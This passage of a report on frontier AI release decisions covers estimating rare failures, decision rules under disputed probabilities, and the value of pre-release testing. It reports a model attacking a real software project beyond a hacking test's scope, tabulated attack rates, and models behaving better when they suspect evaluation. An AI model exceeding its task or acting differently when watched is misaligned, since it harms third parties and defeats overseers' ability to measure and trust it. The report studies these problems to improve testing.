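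Suppose only one answer is harmful, and its probability is 0.0001 in the original and 0.5 in the copy. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the probability in the original. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, none would be harmful 95% of the time. In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

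They then reworded 309 of the questions in 25 ways each and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to forecast the worst of the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but this is much easier than forecasting failures after a release. The second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split could put versions of the same question in both sets.

Neither experiment comes near the scale of a public release. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Their line also depends on ten points, so an unlucky test set can tilt it. Angell and colleagues studied single questions to small models without extended reasoning, and their method needs access to the weights. Most importantly, both methods forecast a behaviour that someone has already named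 and can recognise, from queries like those already seen, so they give no estimate for outcomes that nobody has listed.

### Abilities that tests fail to draw out

A model may pass because the test was too short, or because something in the test stopped it from failing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found examples of both after Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a hacking test in July 2026. The institute put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It also read the models' written reasoning to find out why they didn't try in the other runs (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

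| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
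| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Two models made no attacks in testing, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because it saw practical obstacles, so it might well attack an easier target. Its 500 runs were also not fully independent, because they repeated the same 100 scenarios five times each. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its attack rate of 0.6% if every run is counted, but 3% if each scenario is counted once.

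The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low for another reason. In 153 of its 200 runs, the test was not over when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. Järviniemi and colleagues think longer tests could have produced more attacks.

Testers remove obstacles to draw out a model's full ability. UK AISI gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. The results therefore don't describe the product that customers will use. Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of the institute's 43 original runs, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that these runs lacked the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. Nine in 43 is therefore not a measure of how often a model with those safeguards would fail.

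### Users unlike the testers

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one setting to the other. Language models are especially sensitive to differences in how they are used. Angell and colleagues reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, without designing any of the rewordings as an attack. The probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst of the 25 versions.

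Attackers look for wordings that work, and they try again when one fails. Suppose one use in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 50,000 failures in a billion uses. Tests that contain only ordinary queries would miss all of these failures, no matter how many queries the developer ran. Even a representative set of 3,000 queries would include only about three from attackers and have an 86% chance of showing no successful attack. Developers therefore test attacks separately and use evidence from staged releases to learn what real users do.

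### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the results can overstate or understate the danger. It may infer that its targets are simulated and attack people it would otherwise leave alone, or infer that the testers are checking its conduct and behave better than usual.

In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar gap in Anthropic's own replays of the incident, where Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0–13%. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the newer models were much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, although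 it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may instead be too high, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured the gap between tests and real use more directly. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from anonymised records of the company's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Surprisingly, they did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this difference. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% when they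 thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

Another way to measure the effect is to tell the model about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

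Some research suggests that the problem is small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Knecht and colleagues found models' behaviour changes little when they write that they are being tested, and that Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. The result for Fable 5.1 is consistent with these findings, but the result for Fable 5.2 suggests that they may be becoming outdated. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes that written remarks give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

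Anthropic examines models' internal activity for signs that they recognize a test without saying so. It found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for this effect. OpenAI also reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

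Developers can at least find out which of their tests are easy for a model to recognise as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures this and can be applied to new tests as they appear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports one case in which recognition was serious enough that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment.

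### Claims that a clean record can support

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This result supports a claim about those models on those tasks, but does not establish that the models would never sabotage research. Two of the models also often refused to engage with some of the work, which left less behaviour to judge.

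| Claim | Does a clean record support it? | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 3/n on uses like those tested | Yes, with 95% confidence | Independent tests, a reliable checker and an unchanged model |
| The new model is safer in use than the old one | Partly | The same test conditions for both, and evidence that the ranking holds in real use |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Partly | Evidence that skilled testers tried hard to draw the ability out |
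| The safeguards will stop determined attackers | No, if the testers used only ordinary queries | Tests by people who adapt their attacks |
| The model behaves as well when it does not suspect a test | No | A comparison with real use |
| The model will cause no severe failure in a billion uses | No | Strong evidence from outside the tests |

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* partly supports the second claim. Its test gave the wrong absolute rates, but models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a model without showing that either is safe enough to release.

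Failures deserve more weight than passes, because a single confirmed failure shows that the behaviour is possible. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss a failure in which the model wrote that its target was simulated, since Mythos 5 wrote the same about the real person it attacked. In a simulated replay, they added 16 corrections to its notes to make clear that the person was real and outside the exercise, and an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs.

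## Choosing a decision rule when the probability is disputed

In the invented release decision, experts put the probability p of a severe flaw anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and even 3,000 clean tests can leave their estimates as far apart as before. The developer still has to choose. A decision rule is a procedure for making that choice from the payoffs and whatever people know about p. Several rules are reasonable, and they lead to different choices for the same model.

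A fiftyfold range is not unusual for this kind of risk. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites research on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates from experts and forecasters differed by a factor of about 100.

### Expected value without an agreed probability

The expected value of each option is a simple function of p:

- General release: 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p
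- Staged release: 8 × (1 − p) − 250 × p = 8 − 258p
- Hold: 0

| Option | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8.99 | −0.10 | −40.50 |
| Staged release | 7.74 | 5.42 | −4.90 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experts who agree on every payoff can still disagree about what to do if they estimate the probability differently. One who puts the probability at 0.1% would release the model to everyone, one who puts it at 1% would stage the release, and one who puts it at 5% would hold the model back.

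*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) divides a choice like this into two steps. The decider first discards any dominated option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Almost all researchers accept this step, but it eliminates nothing here because each option is the best one at some value of p. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and for this Dominitz and Manski find reasonable rules but no best rule.

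A developer who wants to maximise expected value needs a single p. Because each formula is linear in p, the developer can average the experts' estimates, giving more weight to experts with better arguments or records. Equal weights on 0.1% and 5% give p = 2.55%. Staged release is then worth 1.4 and general release −15.8, so the developer chooses staged release. If the 5% estimate gets 90% of the weight, p rises to 4.51% and staged release is worth −3.6, so the developer holds.

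One objection to averaging is that nobody knows p, and that it only replaces an argument about p with an argument about weights. The best reply is that decision-makers can change the weights in response to evidence. If the pessimist's reasoning turns out to contain a mistake, they can give that estimate less weight, which changes the average. The rules in the next part use only the highest and lowest estimates, so a discredited estimate at either end keeps its full effect until somebody removes it.

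### Losses without a limit

Expected value has another weakness when losses can be enormous. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 10 units to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit and no benefit can outweigh it. Because the developer misses the flaw a fifth of the time, staged release would also have an infinite expected loss. Expected value therefore could not rank staging above general release.

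The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem. It assumes that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse and that the harm from them has no upper limit.

The usual reply is that real losses are finite, since there are only so many people and so much wealth to lose. A limit on losses makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on the limit. In the example, stopping at a loss of one million gives an expected loss of 40, and stopping at one billion gives 70. The rate at which the probabilities fall matters even more. If each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, instead of ten times, the expected loss is only about 11 even with no limit. The right rate is hard to estimate from data because nobody has observed such large losses. A developer should therefore calculate the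 expected loss with several limits and several rates, and distrust any recommendation that changes with them.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Some rules select an option that does tolerably well across the whole disputed range of p, here 0.1% to 5%, instead of requiring a single value.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in 1950. The worst case for both releases is p = 5%, where general release is worth −40.5 and staged release −4.9. Holding is worth 0 at every p, so the developer holds under maximin.

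Leonard Savage, another statistician, objected in 1951 that looking only at worst cases was too pessimistic, and proposed minimax regret instead. An option's regret in a given state is how much worse it does than the best option in that state. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if p = 0.1% | Regret if p = 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
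| General release | 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Staged release | 1.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Hold | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

General release is the best option at p = 0.1%, where it is worth 8.99, so holding there forgoes 9.0. Holding is the best option at p = 5%. Each option's regret is largest at one end of the range because the payoffs are linear in p. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, so the developer chooses it.

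The two rules disagree because they count different mistakes. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, −4.9 and 0, so it ignores the 7.74 units that staging would gain if the optimist is right. Minimax regret also counts forgone gains as losses, and a regret of 9.0 is larger than one of 4.9. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they give the same choice only in special cases.

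### Objections to maximin

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative", and the description fits its use in release decisions. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) analyses a choice between an existing policy of known value and a new one that could turn out worse. A planner who follows maximin always keeps the existing policy, however strong the evidence for the new one. Holding corresponds to the existing policy here. Even if the benefits of a sound model were 12 units instead of 8, a developer following maximin would still hold, because staged release would be worth −1.1 at p = 5%.

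Maximin is even stricter if the developer applies it to single outcomes instead of expected values. The worst outcome is then −1,000 for general release and −1,050 for staged release, so staged release ranks last even though it was meant to be safer than general release. Applied this way, the rule counts any conceivable disaster in full, however unlikely, and hardly any developer could release anything.

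Defenders of maximin reply that caution is the purpose of the rule. It makes sense when the worst case is ruinous and the safe option really is safe. It also doesn't have to lead to a ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply worst-case reasoning to a regulator that oversees a developer of risky technology. The developer learns privately about the dangers, and the regulator doesn't know what it will learn or how fast. Under the policy with the best worst case, the developer pays a fixed fee and can then proceed freely up to a hard limit on either research or the extent of deployment.

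Without a cap on exposure, the developer grows slightly more confident as long as no disaster occurs, just enough to keep going when the regulator, with the same beliefs, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's losses can then be arbitrarily large. A cap therefore also protects against the unlimited losses that make expected value unworkable as a decision rule. In their model, the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more. The result assumes that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, which is plausible for a company that collects the revenue and bears only part of the harm.

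### Objections to minimax regret

Regret appeals to many analysts because it measures both errors, releasing a flawed model and holding back a sound one, on the same scale. If an option's largest regret is small, that option is close to the best available whatever the truth is. But the rule's result depends heavily on the inputs the developer chooses.

The choice that minimizes the largest regret depends first on which options are available. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, which is to hold the model and pay outsiders to look for the flaw. This loses 5 units if the model is sound and gains 200 if it is flawed, because other developers can then repair the same flaw in their own models. At p = 5% the new option has the highest expected value, 5.25 units, so the regret of staged release at that probability rises from 4.9 to 10.15. The largest regret of holding stays at 9.0, and that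 of the new option is 13.8. The developer should now hold, even though the payoffs of staging and holding haven't changed and the new option isn't chosen.

Adding an option can change how a regret-based rule ranks the existing ones, which many people find irrational. The reply is that regret compares an outcome with the best the developer could have achieved, and a new option can change that. The developer should therefore list all the serious options before calculating anything, and have someone without a stake in the result check the list.

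The range of p matters just as much. If one more expert estimates p at 7%, the largest regret of staged release becomes 10.1, and minimax regret also leads to holding. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026), a study of economic policy, gives general conditions under which doing nothing is the only choice that satisfies both the worst-case rule and minimax regret. Minimax regret therefore does not always justify acting. In the study's simple models, however, a cautious form of action had a bounded worst case and did substantially better than doing nothing across most of the possibilities.

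Dominitz and Manski warn deciders against setting the range so narrow that they claim knowledge nobody has, or so wide that they throw away credible information. They offer no formula for choosing the width, but a developer can at least require the experts at each end of the range to defend their figures, and then recalculate without the highest and lowest.

Minimax regret also brings back a probability indirectly. *Using Ordinal Voting* shows that a planner who uses it to choose between a known policy and an uncertain one acts exactly as if the uncertain policy's value were the midpoint of its range. The same holds for the choice between staging and holding. The value of staged release ranges from −4.9 to 7.74, and its midpoint of 1.4 is higher than the 0 from holding, so the developer stages. That midpoint is also the expected value of staging at p = 2.55%, the average of the highest and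 lowest expert estimates, so the developer has acted on a probability without stating one.

### The Hurwicz rule

Between maximin and pure optimism lies a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. The decider picks a weight a from 0 to 1 and scores each option by

a × best case + (1 − a) × worst case.

With a = 0, the rule is maximin. With a = 0.5, general release scores −15.8, staged release 1.4 and holding 0. The developer in the example holds if a is below about 0.39, chooses staged release if a is between about 0.39 and 0.97, and chooses general release only if a is above that.

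Critics object that the weight a describes the decider's temperament and not the model. The score also depends only on the extremes, so it would be the same whether 99 experts agreed with the optimist or with the pessimist. In its favour, the rule forces a developer to state how optimistic it is being. Nobody in the example has to defend an exact weight, because a wide range of weights leads to staging, but an executive who wants general release would have to defend putting 97% of the weight on the best case.

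### The precautionary principle

When the chance of a catastrophe is disputed, many people first invoke the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This supports putting safeguards on a model before anyone has proved it dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether to release the model.

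The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause severe harm until someone shows that it is safe. Nobody can show that about a frontier model, so a developer following this rule could not deploy it.

But holding may also cause severe harm. Suppose hospitals would have used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and there is a 0.1% chance that its absence leads to a loss of 1,000 units. The strong principle then forbids holding as well as both kinds of release, which leaves the developer with no permitted option. An expected-value calculation only lowers the value of holding from 0 to −1. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that a decision not to deploy a model needs sufficient understanding behind it, just as a decision to deploy does.

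Supporters can reply that the principle should cover only irreversible harm. A developer can end a hold at any time but can never recall weights it has released for download. That distinction is sound, and it gives holding an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But harm from waiting can also be permanent, and then the decision-maker has to compare how likely and how bad the two harms are, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

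### Robust decision making

The rules so far assume that only p is in dispute. In a real release, people also disagree about the size of the harm and about how well the developer would detect it. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, is a way of handling many such disputes at once. Analysts work through the following steps and repeat them as needed:

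1. Agree on the goals, the candidate policies and the quantities that are uncertain.
2. Build a model that calculates how each policy performs for given values of those quantities. One full set of values is a "future".
3. Run every policy through many futures, often thousands, without ranking the futures by probability.
4. Mark the futures in which each policy fails to meet its goal, and look for the conditions those failures share.
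5. Change the policies to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

In an ordinary forecast-based analysis, people must agree about the future before they can compare policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this requirement leads either to gridlock, because nobody agrees on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when the forecast is wrong.

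The invented release decision is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose p is 0.1%, 1% or 5%, the probability that the developer catches the flaw during the stage is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and the loss from full release of a flawed model is 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units. The damage during the stage is fixed at 50 units. These values give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 futures. A policy fails in a future if it falls more than 5 units short of the best of the three policies in that future.

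| Policy | Futures in which it fails | Largest shortfall | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 13 of 27 | 490.5 | Mostly when the loss is 10,000, or when it is 1,000 and p is at least 1% |
| Staged release | 6 of 27 | 244.9 | Mostly when the loss is 10,000 and p is at least 1% |
| Hold | 13 of 27 | 9.9 | Mostly when p is at most 1% and the loss at most 1,000 |

The last column is the most useful. Staging fails in five of the six futures that combine a loss of 10,000 with a p of 1% or more. It fails in one other future, where p is 5%, the loss is 1,000 and the developer has only a 50% chance of catching the flaw. Larger studies use computer programs to search thousands of runs for short descriptions like this.

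The developer and its critics can now narrow their argument to whether a flaw at least 1% likely and ten times as damaging as assumed is plausible enough to guard against. They don't have to agree on p. Better detection is also worth looking into before the next round as a way to improve the policy, because in the runs staging fails in three of the nine futures with a catch probability of 0.5 but in only one of the nine with 0.95.

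The count of failures, 6 for staging and 13 for holding, treats all 27 futures as equally important, which resembles giving them equal probabilities. It also depends on the chosen limit. If the developer tolerates a shortfall of 10 units instead of 5, holding never fails, while staging still fails six times. The count is not meant to decide the matter, and an analyst should report the conditions of failure and the size of the shortfalls alongside it. As a result, the method often clarifies the choice between risks but does not produce a recommendation.

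In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine robust satisficing, the norm that often accompanies the method. The norm is to look for an option that is good enough across a wide range of futures. They draw on decision theory and voting theory for reasons to follow it, and use those reasons to choose among different ways of stating it. This work is needed because, in the example, "good enough" could mean a shortfall of 5 units or of 10, and in most futures or in all of them.

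### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before a policy stops being acceptable. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011), which applies the method to cleaning up pollution, lists three components: a model of how the system behaves, a model of the uncertainty, and required and desired performance goals. The uncertainty model is a set of ranges around the best estimate that widen as a single parameter grows. The analyst widens the range until the policy no longer guarantees the required result. The policy that tolerates the widest range is the most robust.

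Suppose the best estimate of p is 1% and the developer requires an expected loss of no more than 5 units. General release meets this requirement until p reaches about 1.5%, so the estimate can be too low by half a percentage point. Staged release meets it until p reaches about 5.0%, a margin of four points, and holding meets it at any p. If the developer instead requires an expected gain of at least 2 units, holding never qualifies, general release fails even at the best estimate, and staged release tolerates an error of 1.3 points. Reaching a desired expected gain of 7 units would require p to be lower than estimated, by about 0.6 points under staged release and 0.7 points under general release.

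The objection is that the analysis starts from a best estimate, which people lack under deep uncertainty. A margin of four points is reassuring only if the true value is likely to lie within four points of the estimate. When several inputs are uncertain, a different starting point can also change which policy looks most robust. Someone who uses the method can reply that developers usually have a working estimate and are better off knowing how much error their plan can tolerate. For the experts in the example, who disagree by a factor of fifty, it would be safer to repeat the analysis from each expert's estimate.

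### How far anyone has used these methods on frontier AI

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that the suitability of robust decision making and similar methods for frontier AI remained largely untested. They also found that cost-benefit analysis, the usual alternative, is a poor fit for safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, partly because it doesn't handle unquantifiable harms well. Their list of open problems includes which approaches can support deployment decisions when goals conflict and many effects are hard to quantify.

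Other writers have recommended the methods more than they have used them. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to a set of crisis scenarios, so that others could test the plans before a crisis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), advises planners to use AI forecasts to build scenarios, not as single figures to optimise around. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes software that would run AI policies through tens of thousands of futures, which its writer had not seen anyone do in AI governance. Newcomers also face a confusing choice of tools. *Supporting DMDU*, by Kwakkel and Haasnoot, noted that the field lacked a comparative overview and broke its methods into common building blocks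 to provide one.

One later application, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), concerns how an AI company uses its computing power, not whether it releases a model. A regulator must fix how the company divides that power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable, before knowing how well safety research works. Gan describes 13 possibilities and looks for the fixed division with the smallest maximum regret, measured as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what an informed regulator would have chosen.

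In ten of the 13 cases, safety research doesn't also make models more capable, and the chosen division comes within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice. So in this model, not knowing how productive safety research is does little harm, but not knowing whether it speeds up capabilities can leave a larger gap, up to 5.9 points in one main version.

The same exercise shows a limitation of regret that the invented example does not. In that version of the exercise, the chosen division leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25% if the danger continues after development is complete. Regret is low because an informed regulator could have done little better with the allowed options. Gan's probabilities follow from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but the limitation applies to any release decision. A developer that uses minimax regret also needs an absolute limit on risk, because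 the rule can select a terrible option when all the alternatives are terrible too.

### Which rule suits which release

The choice of rule should follow from what the developer knows and from whether it could undo a mistake.

| Situation | Suitable rule | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Measured or broadly agreed probabilities, and losses with a credible upper limit | Expected value | Whether the answer changes with the assumed limit |
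| A disputed probability within a range that all sides accept, and a release the developer can withdraw | Minimax regret | Missing options, extreme estimates and the absolute level of risk |
| A possible loss that is ruinous and irreversible, and a safe alternative | Maximin | Whether holding really is safe |
| Disputes about several inputs at once | Robust decision making | The ranges and the definition of failure |
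| A usable best estimate with an unknown error | Info-gap analysis | Whether the estimate could be far from the truth |

The Hurwicz rule is most useful for checking how optimistic a decision-maker must be to justify a choice. The weak precautionary principle can justify safeguards while the evidence is incomplete, but neither it nor the strong version can rank options that all carry a risk of catastrophe.

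The second row fits the invented model best, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer would therefore release it in stages. The case for maximin would be much stronger if the weights were downloadable, because the developer could not withdraw them. None of the rules accounts for an outcome that nobody has listed. A cap on exposure gives some protection by limiting how many people an unforeseen failure can reach.

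The developer should choose its rule before it sees the final estimates. Maximin and minimax regret lead to opposite choices from the same figures, so a developer that picks its rule afterwards can find a credible argument for the decision it already preferred.

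## Deciding whether more testing is worth the delay

If p is 1%, the developer in the invented example does best by releasing in stages, which is worth 5.42 units. It could also run another test before releasing. If the model is sound, waiting keeps a useful product from its users, so the developer has to judge whether the test result is likely to be worth the delay.

The value of information is how much running a test first improves the expected outcome of the decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how to calculate it for business problems, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts. The analyst does the calculation before the test, by working out what the decision-maker would do after each possible result:

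1. List the results the test could give, and how likely each one is if the model is flawed and if it is sound.
2. Use Bayes' rule to update p for each result.
3. Find the best option at each updated p.
4. Average the values of those best options, weighting each by the probability of its result.
5. Subtract the value of the best option without the test.

The answer is the most that the developer should pay for the test, counting the cost of the delay.

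### A worked test

Suppose the test detects a severe flaw with probability 0.8 and wrongly flags a sound model with probability 0.1. Of 10,000 models like this one, 100 would have a severe flaw and 9,900 would be sound.

| Result | Flawed models | Sound models | Updated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 8,910 | 20 ÷ 8,930 = 0.22% |
| Alarm | 80 | 990 | 80 ÷ 1,070 = 7.5% |

More than nine in ten alarms are false, because sound models are much more common than flawed ones. An alarm still raises p enough to change the decision.

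| Result | Probability | General release | Staged release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.893 | 7.74 | 7.42 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0.107 | −65.5 | −11.3 | 0 |

After a pass the developer releases the model to everyone, and after an alarm it holds. The decision is now worth

0.893 × 7.74 + 0.107 × 0 = 6.91,

compared with 5.42 without the test. The test therefore justifies a delay that costs up to 1.49 units. If each week of waiting costs 0.2 units, that is a little over seven weeks.

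Most of the gain, 1.21 units, comes from holding after an alarm. The other 0.28 units come from moving to general release after a pass. This second gain is fragile because general release beats staging only when p is below about 0.27%, and a pass lowers p only to 0.22%.

A test that never made a mistake would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 5.42 = 4.48 units. This is the expected value of perfect information, which Raiffa and Schlaifer use as a ceiling on what any test is worth. The developer can reject any test that costs more than 4.48 units without studying it further.

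### A test that the model recognises

A test catches fewer flaws if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. All eight large models in the main experiment of *Evaluation Faking* (2025) did this to varying degrees. If the probability of catching a flaw falls to 0.4, a pass lowers p only to 0.67%, where staging is still best, and an alarm raises it to 3.9%, where holding is best. The decision is then worth 0.897 × 6.274 = 5.63 units, a gain of 0.21. At 0.2 units a week, that offsets about one week of delay.

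A developer that doesn't know the test has become weaker will see a pass, believe that p is 0.22%, and release the model to everyone. Its true expected value is then 2.91 units, below the 5.42 it would have had with no test. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes, proves that free evidence never lowers expected value, but the proof assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the evidence is.

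The developer could estimate the figures of 0.8 and 0.1 for a real test by running it on older models whose flaws are now known, although a newer model may be better at recognising the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory to study evaluations, which makes sense here because the catch rate depends partly on the model's strategy.

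### Flaws that both the test and the stage miss

The calculations so far assume that the test and the staged release catch flaws independently, so a flaw that gets past the test still has a 0.8 chance of being caught during the staged release. In practice, both may rely on the same monitoring software or the same assumptions about users, and so miss the same flaws.

Suppose instead that the stage catches every flaw the weaker test catches, and some others. Of 100 flawed models, the test catches 40, the stage catches those and 40 more, and 20 escape both. After a pass, the stage's chance of catching a remaining flaw falls from 4 in 5 to 2 in 3. After an alarm, the stage is certain to catch any flaw, so staging is worth more than holding. The developer should therefore stage the release whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing. If the developer assumes that the test and the stage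 catch flaws independently, and holds after an alarm, it gets 4.83 units, which is again worse than not testing.

The stronger test is still worth at least 1.49 units even if it catches exactly the same flaws as the stage, because general release after a pass doesn't rely on the stage. But a cautious developer that staged the release after a pass would get no protection from doing so, because the stage would miss every remaining flaw.

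### What the test is worth to each expert

Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that whether to test at all depends critically on the probabilities people start with, and experts disagree about those probabilities for frontier AI.

| Starting p | Best choice without a test | Gain from a perfect test | Gain if the test catches 80% of flaws | Gain if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | General release | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
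| 1% | Staged release | 4.48 | 1.49 | 0.21 |
| 5% | Hold | 9.50 | 4.34 | 0 |

All three experts would run the stronger test if doing so meant a loss of less than 0.40 units, so they can agree to test without agreeing on p. The most pessimistic expert gains the most from the test, because a pass would justify a staged release that this expert would otherwise oppose.

The weaker test is worth nothing to the same expert. A pass lowers p from 5% to 3.4%, but staging is worthwhile only below about 3.1%, so the expert holds after either result. Two such tests would be worth 1.66 units together if they missed flaws independently, because passing both would lower p to 2.3%. A developer should therefore value the tests as a set before dropping those that look useless alone.

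### Tests that cannot change the choice

A test has no value for a decision if every possible result leads to the same choice, however accurate the test is. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for AI systems that answer questions from stored documents. It assigns each measurement to one of three modes: block, review or observe. A fixed list of critical failures always blocks release. The system reports all other observe-mode measurements, but they never affect the release decision, so delaying a release to collect one would gain nothing for that release.

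A measurement may still be useful even if it doesn't change the deployment decision. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of an evaluation that finds a weakness in how a coding agent debugs programs. The finding helps engineers fix the weakness, but whether the weakness should block deployment depends on how often users encounter it and how serious the consequences are. Developers should decide what a test is for before they delay a release for it.

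A test also loses value if managers won't act on its result. If they would stage the release even after an alarm, the stronger test in the example is worth 0.28 units instead of 1.49. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires senior leaders to review the safeguards evaluation as part of a go/no-go decision. This review means the results can influence the decision, but it doesn't guarantee that an alarm will stop a release.

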